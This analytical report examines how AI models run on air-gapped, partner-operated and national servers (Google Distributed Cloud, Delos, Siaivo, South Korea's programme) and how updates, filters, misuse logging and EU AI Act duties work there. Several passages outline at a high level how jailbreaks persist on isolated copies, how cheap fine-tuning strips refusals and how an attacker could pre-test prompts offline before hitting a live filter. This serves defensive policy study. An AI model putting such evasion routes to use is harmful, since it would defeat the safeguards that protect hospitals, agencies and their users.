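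Google already sells a disconnected service, the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on hardware that Google supplies and needs no link to Google or the internet. With the connected version, Google manages the software on the customer's own hardware. In April, Google executive Shirodkar (2025) announced Gemini for both versions and promised a public preview in the third quarter. By 27 August, Gemini was generally available on the air-gapped version and in preview on the connected one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

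It is harder to establish which Gemini models run there now. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model planned for isolated sites. In April 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of "the latest Gemini Flash models" for connected customers, "joining our existing support" for air-gapped ones. It gives no version numbers and doesn't make clear whether air-gapped customers have the same models. Google's *Available Generative AI models*, a guide to the air-gapped version, lists only two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching. Google may give customers a fuller list, but without one, outsiders can't tell how capable the isolated models are or which known jailbreaks still work on them.

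Meinhardt and colleagues place Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud in the same category as Google's air-gapped version. Local staff would also have to bring in its updates. But when Google announced its plans in 2025, TechTarget reported that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models had no on-premises version, and that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't support on-premises use of their latest models. Unless that has changed, an agency can run a leading proprietary American model on its own isolated machines with Google but not with Microsoft.

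### How an update crosses the gap

Google's *Software support and deprecation policy* makes "Infrastructure Operators" responsible for updating an air-gapped installation. The policy doesn't specify whether they work for the customer, a contractor or someone else. Google also lets partners resell the service, in which case the partner takes the customer's place in the contract.

An update to an air-gapped site goes through roughly these steps:

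1. Google publishes a package, which may be a new version, a patch or a hotfix (a small repair for one version).
2. An operator downloads the package on a machine with internet access and carries it to the site. Google's *Update and patch device* describes this for a smaller air-gapped appliance, whose operator fetches files from Google's online storage and transfers them to a separate upgrade machine.
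3. Software at the site checks the package's certificates to confirm where it came from.
4. Local staff test the package and decide whether to approve it. Google's update policy leaves any such testing to them.
5. The site's administrators set a maintenance window, and the operators install the package.

Google wants operators to install patches as soon as possible. They have 60 days to install a new version, and 120 at the latest unless Google directs otherwise. They can skip patches to catch up, but they must install every version in order, so a site three versions behind needs three upgrades. Google says the hotfixes for version 1.16.1 aren't cumulative, so a site that installs only the third still lacks whatever the first one fixed.

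On the connected version, Google supplies, deploys and manages the Gemini software, while the customer looks after the hardware, according to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Customers can schedule maintenance windows for the platform software and set periods when Google may not update it, according to Google's *Support for Distributed Cloud connected*.

An update to an OpenAI model on Delos would probably pass through three companies. OpenAI would release the new version, Microsoft would adapt it to the edition of Azure that Delos runs, and Delos would test, approve and install it. This sequence is an inference from each company's role, and their contracts may shorten it. If it is right, any of the three could delay an update, and a German agency would have to find out which one was responsible.

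### An illustration of how long a fix waits

Suppose a provider sends packages to isolated sites every quarter (90 days) and finishes a fix at a random time within the quarter. The fix waits up to 90 days for the next package, and 45 days on average. One fix in three waits more than 60 days. The table adds the time that local staff take to install the fix. The quarterly schedule and the five days for a hotfix are assumptions, while 60 and 120 days are Google's limits for new versions.

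| Route | Average wait for a package | Time until installed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central service | None | A day or less | A day or less |
| Quarterly package, installed at once | 45 days | None | 45 days |
| Quarterly package, installed on day 60 | 45 days | 60 days | 105 days |
| Quarterly package, installed on day 120 | 45 days | 120 days | 165 days |
| Hotfix, sent as soon as it is ready | None | 5 days | 5 days |

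Google's practice looks better with its hotfixes included than it does from the quarterly rows alone. The hotfixes for version 1.15.1 are numbered up to 17, and the second included fixes for three publicly catalogued security flaws. An urgent fix therefore needn't wait for the next version. Google (2026) released version 1.16.2 on 27 July, and the first hotfix for that version updated the software that runs Gemini. Google also added a way to download only the files that have changed, which makes packages smaller and easier to carry.

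A flaw takes longer to fix across several sites than at one. If ten sites each finish installing the update at a random point within 60 days, the average site is done after 30 days, but the slowest takes about 55 on average. (For *n* sites and a limit of *T* days, the slowest takes an average of *T* × *n*/(*n* + 1) days.) The provider can't treat the flaw as closed until the last site reports back, and an isolated site may not report at all.

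A delay of 45 days is less dangerous on an isolated machine than on a public API, because only people with access to the site can try a new jailbreak on the isolated model. A partner-operated cloud gives weaker protection. If civil servants log in to Delos from ordinary offices, someone who steals one of their passwords might be able to log in too, and slow fixes would matter more.

### Filters, withdrawals and misuse

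A changed safety filter should be the easiest fix to deliver, because the model can stay as it is. Staff at isolated sites already carry in new virus definitions and could deliver a filter in much the same way. But Google's update policy covers platform software and doesn't mention filters or model weights. Neither do the release notes and hotfix lists for version 1.16.2. None of these documents specifies whether air-gapped Gemini has a separate filter, whether operators can loosen it, or whether Google can update it without replacing the model.

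On Delos, OpenAI's filters would have to run beside the model in Germany, because sending requests to OpenAI for checking would defeat much of the purpose of having a German operator.

Google can't switch off a model in an air-gapped installation. It can publish a version that leaves the model out, stop supporting the old version and rely on its contract with the customer. Its published rules are designed for gradual change. Google gives at least a year's notice before anything that would break a customer's applications, and it supports each version for a year. It can also ask customers to move to a newer version if it can't patch a critical security vulnerability in an older one. It is unclear whether a serious jailbreak would count. Even if it did, Google could only ask, and the old copy would run until local staff removed it.

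A partner-operated cloud might withdraw a model much faster than it installs one, since staff don't need to test a model before turning it off. If OpenAI found a dangerous flaw and Delos agreed, Delos could block access within hours. But if an order came from Washington with little evidence behind it, like the one in June, a German operator might refuse to cut off a public service, or ask a German court first. The German government would probably see that as a benefit of the arrangement, although the same reluctance could delay a justified recall.

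Reports of misuse start with the logs. According to Sambi, Google's AI gateway, a program that directs requests to models on Distributed Cloud, can log every call. Suppose an analyst at a government agency uses air-gapped Gemini to write code for breaking into a former employer's network. The gateway records the calls on the agency's own machines. If somebody reviews the log, the agency can suspend the analyst and investigate. Google learns of the case only if the agency tells it, and secrecy rules may prevent the agency from including the prompts. If there is a reseller between the agency and Google, the report may have to go through that company too.

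The update policy and release notes do not set a minimum period for keeping these logs or require anyone to report misuse, though Google's contracts may.

The connected version sends Google more data, mostly performance measurements collected through Google's monitoring service. Prompts and answers stay on the customer's network. Applications there reach Gemini through service accounts, which identify a program rather than a person, so a customer that wants to know who typed a harmful prompt has to record the user's identity in its own application.

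In OpenAI for Germany, either Delos or the agencies would presumably hold the logs. OpenAI could still get some warning if German officials let its monitoring software read them.

### What buyers gain from the delay

An agency that tries each update on spare machines first can catch faults before its staff lose the service. In its release notes, Google reported that a program that manages graphics processors, the chips that run the models, could fail to load during upgrades to version 1.16.1. Google listed a fix in version 1.16.2, which had its own known errors during upgrades from some earlier versions. On a central service, a faulty update can reach every customer on the same day.

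New safety filters also need local testing. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable after the June shutdown blocked more harmless coding requests, and a filter meant to stop questions about poisons could likewise block legitimate questions from a hospital's pharmacists. The hospital could run a few hundred of its ordinary requests through the new filter, see what it blocks and ask for changes. It would have to weigh the benefit of testing against the risk of keeping the old filter in the meantime.

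Some public bodies benefit from keeping the same model version. If an immigration office uses a model to summarise applications, a new version in March could summarise the same facts differently from the one used in February. The office can compare the two before it switches and record which version it used for each case. Its earlier accuracy tests also remain valid as long as the model stays the same.

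Continued service is the benefit that draws the most attention. Google describes its air-gapped racks as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", so they would keep running after a cut cable, a failure in Google's public cloud, or an order that forced Google to end its online services. After such an order, though, the operator would get no more security patches from Google and might struggle to replace hardware that Google supplied.

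Meinhardt and colleagues also report doubts about how independent these products make European defence agencies, because many agencies rely so heavily on Microsoft, Google and Oracle that a foreign "kill switch" could still affect them. An isolated model is of limited use in a crisis if the agency's email and identity checks run on a supplier's ordinary cloud.

Buyers could keep much of the stability and avoid much of the delay by updating models and filters on separate schedules. An agency might keep one model for a year but agree to install urgent filter changes within a week. The provider would then have to ship filters separately and test each one against every model version still in use, which would add to its costs.

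### Whether local operation escapes US law

The CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, covers data that a company under US jurisdiction possesses or controls, even when the servers are abroad. Files stored in Paris are therefore covered if Microsoft can retrieve them. Two French partner clouds, S3NS and Bleu, try to keep control of the data from their American suppliers. S3NS runs on Google's technology, and Bleu, which belongs to the telecoms company Orange and the IT firm Capgemini, runs on Microsoft's. Both have sought SecNumCloud qualification, France's highest standard for cloud security, under which data stays subject to European law.

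If a US prosecutor ordered Google to hand over a French ministry's conversations with a model on S3NS, Google could reply that S3NS holds the records and that Google has no administrative access to them. The prosecutor would then have to seek help from the French authorities, who could refuse. But Google's reply would be false if its engineers could log in to repair a fault, or if an update sent copies of the data to Google. French staff who inspect updates before installing them therefore protect the ministry's legal position as well as its computers.

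German ownership makes a US demand for data harder but does not rule it out, because the operator may have its own ties to the United States. SAP is German, but its shares trade in New York and it does business in America, which could give US courts a basis for jurisdiction over it. A demand for data on Delos would then raise the question of whether SAP controls that data, and German law might forbid SAP to comply.

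Only staff who live in the EU operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, but Amazon owns it entirely, through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower than that of the partner-operated clouds, probably because a US court could order the American parent to get the data from its subsidiaries.

None of this protects a buyer against export controls, which restrict what a company may supply. The June order didn't require Anthropic to hand over anyone's data. A similar order against Google could leave S3NS in full control of French records but without the next version of Gemini. S3NS might be able to keep running the current version if it had a copy on its own machines, but it would lose access at once if it only passed requests on to Google.

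Legal protection also conflicts with monitoring by the provider, because a US court could order OpenAI to produce any readable prompts it received from Delos. Sending OpenAI alerts without the prompts would expose much less.

### Fewer users, but less for the provider to see

Isolated systems have few users, and those users are known to their employers. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singapore government bodies, including GovTech, and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. A criminal can't open an account on such a system with a stolen credit card, and an employee who misuses the model risks losing their job and perhaps a security clearance.

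An example with invented numbers shows how much vetting would have to reduce attempted misuse. Suppose 100 in every million users of a hosted service attempt serious misuse, and the provider misses 20% of them, or 20 people. At an isolated site, suppose local staff miss 70%, because they have less experience and can't compare their logs with anyone else's. Vetting would have to reduce the number who try from 100 per million to about 29 to leave the same 20 undetected. That 3.5-fold reduction seems plausible for cleared staff at a defence agency. It is less certain for a system open to much of the German civil service, where employers hired people for ordinary office work and vetted most of them only lightly.

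Counting undetected cases leaves out how much harm each one does. An insider at an intelligence agency may have access to secret files and to networks that an outside attacker couldn't reach, so a single case could be worse than dozens on a public service.

Vetting also does not prevent misuse that the institution itself approves, such as a security service using an isolated model to sort journalists' messages. The provider's most important decision about such a customer is whether to supply the model at all. After delivery, only domestic courts, parliaments and inspectors can intervene.

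An isolated site can receive Google's fixes without reporting new attacks back. If an employee there discovers a new jailbreak, Google can't learn from it or protect its other customers against it unless someone writes it up. Staff could do this without releasing secrets by reproducing the technique with harmless text and sending Google only that example. A national security office could collect such examples from several sites and pass on the ones that recur, which would also hide which agency found each one.

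## Ukraine and South Korea: models run without a foreign provider

An air-gapped copy of Gemini still depends on Google for updates and support. Ukraine and South Korea want models they can keep running without a foreign provider. Ukraine plans to host models on its own servers, including one adapted from Google's open weights, while South Korea is paying its own companies to train models from scratch.

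### Ukraine's preference for its own servers

On 7 July 2026, Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at Ukraine's digital ministry, said the country would favour models it can run on its own infrastructure and limit its use of models that stay under the provider's control. Reuters' *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* puts Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models among those that stay under the provider's control. Kyslyi doesn't mind where a model comes from. He called the model "essentially a commodity" and said any company that supplies a copy for Ukraine's servers can compete.

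Kyslyi said the June order against Anthropic had reinforced this policy. The policy predates the order, since the ministry had agreed a year earlier to build a national model with Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. Ukraine is still the clearest case so far of a government citing the shutdown as a reason for its choice of models. But the policy is a stated preference that the ministry hasn't yet put into practice everywhere.

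The AI assistant in Diia, the government's app for public services, runs on Gemini, which Google hosts on servers in the European Union. Google provides the service free, and Kyslyi calls it an interim solution. The ministry removes personal data from each query before sending it to Gemini.

Suppose a woman asks the assistant how to claim a payment for her wounded son. Software can easily delete her name and tax number, but her son's injury, rank and home town are harder to remove because the answer may depend on them. If the town is small, those details could identify him.

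Removing personal data also splits the evidence of misuse between Google and the ministry. If someone uses the assistant to draft scam letters, Google can read the queries but presumably can't tell which citizen sent them. The ministry could trace the sender if it keeps the necessary records. Google could alert the ministry or cut off the whole assistant, but it couldn't suspend just that user.

### A national model that isn't out yet

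Ukraine's own model is called Siaivo ("radiance"). Kyivstar is paying for the model and training it from Google's open-weight Gemma, and will then hand it to the state. The ministry coordinates the experts and data collection. Kyslyi said the ministry had also considered open models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and that Gemma and the Mistral models matched hosted models on many tests.

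Siaivo had not been released by late November 2026. Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком. Як Україна створює національний ШІ* reports that the partners missed targets of December 2025 and late spring 2026. In June they were still finishing a 4-billion-parameter trial model, which they used to practise training and testing before starting on a larger one. The digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, now expects a test version by the end of December and public access in January 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"*.

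The January date looks optimistic. On 9 November, Kyivstar's chief executive said the company had received access to the first Ukrainian datasets, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Kyivstar aims to become leading AI player in Ukraine* (2026). The same day, InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026) carried an appeal for volunteers to check machine-read text against scans of archive documents.

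Reports disagree about which model Siaivo is based on. Економічна правда says it uses Gemma 4, while Мінфін's *Україна готує власний аналог ChatGPT* (2026) cites Kyivstar as saying it uses Gemma 3. A safety tester would need to know which version to compare Siaivo with.

The partners have described their tests but don't appear to have published any results. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reports that more than 70 specialists will assess the model's language, knowledge of culture and history, ethics, legality and technical quality. The listed safety criteria cover invented facts, disinformation, bias and discrimination, but not help with malware or weapons. The article also says a small prototype passed a closed test in June 2025, but the partners only signed their agreement that month, so the date is probably wrong.

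Leaving out dangerous capabilities may matter little if Siaivo is no more capable than Gemma, which attackers can already download, but it would matter if the Ukrainian training weakened Gemma's refusals. Ukraine plans to publish the basic version of Siaivo, so outsiders will be able to check this by comparing the two models' refusals in English and Ukrainian without anyone's permission. Only OpenAI and Estonia can test Estonia's school tutor this way without permission.

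### South Korea's competition

South Korea launched its national foundation-model programme in June 2025. The government lends companies computing power and eliminates some of them after each evaluation. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the aim was a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

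| Stage | Teams competing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluation, January 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud, NC AI | Naver Cloud and NC AI eliminated |
| Extra selection, early 2026 | New applicants and eliminated teams | Start-up Motif Technologies joins |
| Second evaluation, August 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif | Motif eliminated |
| Third evaluation, result due February 2027 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | Two finalists |

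LG won every part of the first evaluation, with 33.6 points out of 40 on benchmarks, 31.6 out of 35 from experts and all 25 from users. Naver Cloud's score also put it in the top four, but it broke the programme's rule on what counts as domestic. Under the science ministry's definition, quoted in ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026), a team must design the architecture, build the dataset and train the model from freshly initialised weights, so fine-tuning a foreign model doesn't qualify.

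Naver had used another developer's encoders, the parts of a model that turn video and sound into numbers the model can process. In Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a translated briefing, the ministry accepts that developers often borrow encoders but objects that Naver left the borrowed weights frozen and did not train them further. Naver later said that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the evaluation had already ended. The ministry promised to make the rule more specific and to score later entries by how much of the training each team had done itself.

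This rule tests whether a country could still make models if foreign developers stopped publishing theirs. Reuters reported in July that China, whose models dominate the open-weight market, was considering curbs on its best ones. But the rule has little to do with who controls a model in use. Naver held its own copy of the encoders, which no supplier could have taken back. Siaivo would fail the Korean test outright, although Ukraine will control its copy as fully as LG controls its model.

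A Korean team that trains a model from scratch must also do all the safety training itself, including finding its own examples of dangerous requests. Kyivstar's engineers start with the refusals that Google trained into Gemma and have to avoid damaging them.

The rule doesn't cover chips, and the programme still relies on American hardware, though Upstage is working with a Korean chip designer, FuriosaAI. The government provided about 768 Nvidia B200 processors in the first half of 2026 and plans to provide about 1,000 in the second half. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reports an official estimate of 120 billion won for six months' rental, or 40 billion per team.

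### How much safety counted

Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) gives most of the scores from the second evaluation. The ministry released them only after critics complained about secrecy, and it still hasn't published each team's total.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of four teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
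| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a global benchmark | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| Korean benchmark by NIA, a state agency | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.8 | 29.5 (LG) |
| 49 professional users and 185 citizens | 25 | 17.6 | 11.6 of 15 from professionals (SK Telecom); 7.6 of 10 from citizens (LG) |

Safety is one of seven areas in the NIA benchmark, alongside subjects such as mathematics and Korean. If all seven count equally, safety is worth about 2 points out of 100. It can't have affected the ranking much, because the best and worst scores on the benchmark differed by at most 1.4 points. The average was 13.05 and the best score was 13.4, so the weakest team must have scored at least 12.0.

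Experts could also reward safety. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that the experts rated LG highly for managing AI risks, and that LG's model ranked ninth in the world on a measure of how well models avoid inventing answers. But practical use carried more weight. Motif had the best global benchmark score but lost its place because the judges found its model less usable.

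Safety testing also took place outside the scoring. In an interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), the director of South Korea's AI Safety Institute said the institute had evaluated the programme's models, but he gave no results. The institute had kept its evaluations private since opening in November 2024, but *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that it decided in June to start publishing them step by step.

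The institute can't approve or stop a release. It gives its findings to the developer and the government, which decide whether to launch the model or restrict some of its functions. A team could therefore do badly in the institute's tests and still advance, unless the ministry acted on the results. This puts the ministry in an awkward position because it also wants its national champions to succeed.

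### The four questions

The table compares the model Ukraine uses now with the one it is building and with South Korea's. The last two columns apply only if developers publish the weights, as Ukraine plans to do and the Korean ministry encourages.

| | Diia assistant on Gemini | Siaivo, once released | South Korea's national models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see misuse? | Google sees queries without personal data; the ministry can monitor its app | Whoever runs each copy | The developer on its own service; otherwise whoever runs each copy |
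| Who can change or withdraw the model? | Google, immediately | The state, on its own servers only | The developer, on its own service only |
| Whose rules apply? | Google's and the ministry's | Ukrainian law and the operator's rules, on top of Google's original training | Korean law and the developer's rules |
| What does the country still depend on? | Google, for everything | Google's next Gemma, and chips | Nvidia's chips |

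Once Ukraine publishes Siaivo, it will have no more control over other people's copies than Google has over downloaded copies of Gemma. A fraudster abroad could use the model to write convincing Ukrainian, and the ministry that commissioned it could not cut off the fraudster's access.

Updates also become harder for a country that adapts someone else's model. If Google publishes a new Gemma that resists a particular jailbreak, Siaivo won't have that resistance, because its weights come from the older version. Kyivstar would have to adapt the new model and test it again, or train Siaivo separately to resist the technique. A filter in front of the model would be quicker to add, at least for the copies the government runs.

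Such a filter would still be useful. An attacker who downloads Siaivo can try thousands of prompts in private, with no rate limit or log, and then use the successful ones on a government chatbot. If the ministry kept its filter's weights secret, the attacker would have to use the live service to test whether those prompts get past the filter, and staff could notice.

### Can local operators do the provider's job?

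Knowing the country is an advantage. The Korean institute's director says the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English. Asia Today's *KT, 한국사회에 맞는 AI 안정성 평가 기준 개발* describes a test for such differences that the telecoms company KT and Korea University have built. It contains 14,135 items that combine text and images, some about Korean matters such as rental-deposit fraud and the dispute over the Dokdo islands. The researchers used it to test 12 models, including Gemma.

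Software generates the test's questions, pictures and attempted jailbreaks, so KT says other countries could adapt it without local experts. The team has tried a Japanese version. Ukraine could use the same method, though it should still involve Ukrainians. Asking which power station supplies a town may be harmless in Denmark, but the answer could help someone plan a missile strike in Ukraine. A general test of harmful requests might not include such a question.

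Local law also gives a national operator duties and powers that a foreign provider lacks. If a civil servant misuses Siaivo, the ministry can identify the person, preserve the records and call the police without sending a request abroad.

South Korea has the stronger safety institution of the two, though its director openly acknowledges gaps. Developers don't invite the institute to test new models just because it wants to, so he wants to obtain access through law and diplomacy. He has asked the government for a test site cut off from outside networks, where a misbehaving AI agent can't damage other systems. Testing agents also takes more computing power than checking their answers, because evaluators must watch a long task from start to finish and repeat it.

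He wants specialist companies to take on some of the institute's work, because someone who can judge a model's help with chemical weapons probably can't judge whether it is addictive to teenagers. On 12 November, the ministry and the institute also appointed 80 members of the public to report errors and risks, and the institute hopes to open a public reporting website early next year. These reports could reveal bad advice or offensive answers, but they are less likely to reveal an intruder secretly using a model to write malware.

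Ukraine's arrangements are harder to judge. Its 70 specialists will assess the model's quality, but that doesn't include monitoring for misuse after release. The ministry doesn't appear to have announced a monitoring team, a period for keeping logs or a procedure for withdrawing Siaivo from public services, though it may be working on these privately. As a country at war, Ukraine already has experienced cyber-defence staff, but they also have other urgent work.

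Information about attacks elsewhere is the hardest thing for either country to replace. Anthropic's public report on the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, didn't include the traces that a Ukrainian or Korean operator would need to search for the same group. Providers could share such details confidentially with national institutes. The Korean director similarly proposes procedures for foreign organisations to report accidents that harm people in South Korea and help investigate them. He also wants operators to record what each agent was told and what it did, so investigators can tell a harmful instruction from a model's mistake.

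All of this assumes that the operator wants to prevent the misuse. Ansari found that no current mechanism adequately governs a highly capable state that runs models itself.

### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which limits what anyone can do with a self-hosted copy. The Korean evaluation gives some indication of the gap. In August 2026, Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 16 points behind the world's top model. It ranked about sixth among open-weight models, so the gap was probably smaller for the best of them. Some people suspected teams of tuning their models to the test, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

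South Korea's gap had been 19 points at the first evaluation in January. If it kept shrinking by 3 points every seven months, it would close in another three years, though two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast. The programme has also dropped the model closest to the top. If the 25 points for this index were awarded in proportion to the index scores, the three remaining teams averaged about 35 on the index, roughly 28 points behind the leader. A model would have needed about 60 to reach 95% of the leader's score.

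For safety, the gap is useful mainly because it gives defenders time. Suppose a closed model learns to break into well-defended networks in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in October. For nine months, the closed model's provider can watch for attacks and ban accounts, while software companies use the model to find and fix their own flaws. From October, anyone with suitable hardware can use the open-weight model to attack without a provider watching, and nobody can recall it. The delay makes a hospital much safer if it has installed the fixes by then, and otherwise doesn't help it.

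An overall score can also overstate the protection, because a model that is well behind on average may do just as well on a particular dangerous task. For example, one of Anthropic's small models could reproduce the exploit behind the June order.

The same gap is also a disadvantage for countries that avoid hosted models. It may not matter for an assistant that explains benefit forms, and South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argues that many industries need a cheap, secure and specialised model more than a huge one. The gap matters more in cyber defence, because an attacker may be using the best model available. Bae cites cyber threats as a reason for a second programme to develop frontier (most capable) models. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on it,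 starting in March 2027.

Some experts doubt that the original programme will serve a purpose if the new one succeeds. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the more capable model. South Korea would also have to decide whether to release that model's weights. Releasing them would end the delay that makes closed models easier to defend against. Keeping the model on a hosted service would keep monitoring and recall possible, but foreign governments using it would depend on South Korea. Ukraine is trying to avoid that kind of dependence on American companies.

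## The European Union: common safety duties and separate hosting

Ukraine and South Korea each write their own rules for the models they run, while the 27 members of the European Union share one set. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same duties whether the model runs in Virginia, on a partner's servers in Paris or on the buyer's own machines. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would steer public bodies towards cloud services that keep their data in Europe. The AI Act works well only if information about misuse reaches the company that made the model, and the proposed cloud law could keep some of that information from leaving Europe.

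### What a provider must do wherever the model runs

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also write technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model.

The main safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

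A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 27 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens uses about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

The provider of a model above the line must also:

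- test it, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on

A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 adds detail, including a list of systemic risks such as major accidents, loss of control and help with making chemical or biological weapons. Providers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, but Schwab and colleagues point out that this gives them no legal presumption of compliance. Only an official harmonised standard would create that presumption, and none exists yet for these models. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, also removed the Commission's power to extend the code to companies that haven't signed it.

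Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over whether such rules raise standards outside Europe. Christoph (2026) argues that a provider can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Making a different version for each market would cost too much, so, in this view, companies that sign will follow the code worldwide.

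Iradukunda is probably right about trained refusals, but a company can easily run filters and keep logs in one country and not in another.

### When another firm hosts or changes the model

Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Hosting a model doesn't make a cloud company its provider. If OpenAI's models run on Delos, the German partner cloud, OpenAI will therefore still be responsible for the security of servers it doesn't own. The Act's rules on general-purpose models also don't require Delos to tell OpenAI about misuse. OpenAI would have to cover both server security and misuse reporting in its contract.

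A firm that modifies a model can become a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For example, if the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm becomes a provider once its retraining uses more than 10²⁵. Its documentation then has to cover only its changes.

Most adaptation uses far less than that. Someone can fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmful requests with well under a thousandth of the original computation, so a firm that strips out the safeguards would normally have no duties as a model provider. Although computation is easy to measure, it is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is, since a firm could acquire duties by spending enormous sums on strengthening the safeguards.

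In Estonia, OpenAI adapts its own model for the school tutor and so remains the provider. If another company won the new contract with a lightly adapted open-weight model, the model-level duties would stay with the original developer, which might have no dealings with Estonia. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a European firm that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the provider and has to document training it never saw.

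Providers of free and open-source models needn't prepare the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, even though it can't see how people use their copies. It can follow the news and ask users to report problems, as the Code of Practice encourages, but it won't learn much about an operator that shares no information.

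Small models create a different gap. If an EU government built a national model with 4 billion parameters, the size of Ukraine's trial version, it would almost certainly be below the systemic-risk line, so nobody would have to report an incident with it to the AI Office. The Act also excludes AI systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, an exclusion that applies to many of the most likely buyers of air-gapped systems.

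### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model through its API or examine its source code, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

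A European recall would differ from the American order of June 2026. The AI Act sets out the grounds for a recall and gives the provider a right to be heard, which Anthropic complained it did not get in Washington. The recall would also apply to the EU market rather than the whole world. The Commission would address it to the provider, which would then have to get any partner cloud to switch off its copy of the model.

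The Commission had obtained access to Anthropic's latest models by June, before it had the power to compel it. Its formal powers have applied for only four months, too short a time to show whether it will use them against a large American company. It can also request documents without announcing the request, so outsiders may not see the early stages of a case. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, a critic of the EU's approach, who considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile.

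### A death after an attack through a partner's server

Suppose a Belgian hospital uses an American company's model on a partner-operated cloud in Belgium. The model is above the systemic-risk threshold, and its developer has signed the Code of Practice. An intruder steals an employee's access key, bypasses the model's refusals and uses it to write software that locks the hospital's computers. A patient dies in the ambulance taking her to another hospital.

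Under the AI Act, a death is a serious incident if an AI system contributed to it, even indirectly. The EU's cybersecurity directive (NIS2) and data-protection law also apply.

| Who | What they know at first | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its systems are down and a patient has died | The national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours, with more detail within 72; the data-protection authority within 72 hours |
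| Cloud operator | Its logs show what the intruder asked, if anyone looks | The hospital, if the operator discovers a breach of personal data |
| Model provider | Nothing | The AI Office, within 10 days of learning that its model was involved |

The 10-day limit for deaths comes from the Code of Practice. The Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay".

Suppose investigators read the cloud operator's logs on day 20 and discover that the intruder used the model. The operator's contract requires it to tell the provider, which it does on day 25. The provider can then wait until day 35 to report to the AI Office. For five weeks, other hospitals could run the same model without being warned about the jailbreak. If the contract had no such clause and nobody else told the provider, the 10-day reporting period might never begin.

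The cybersecurity authority knows about the attack after a day, but not about the model. Once it learns about the model, it could call the provider or the AI Office, which would probably be fastest. It should also inform other affected member states and the EU's cybersecurity agency, especially if the incident concerns more than one country. This attack affected only Belgium, so the authority might not report it outside the country. The AI Office can pass on what the provider reports, but the provider doesn't have to warn every operator of the same model, and nobody has to inform Ukraine or South Korea.

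If the hospital's application counted as high-risk, the firm that built it would eventually have to report to a Belgian authority too. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

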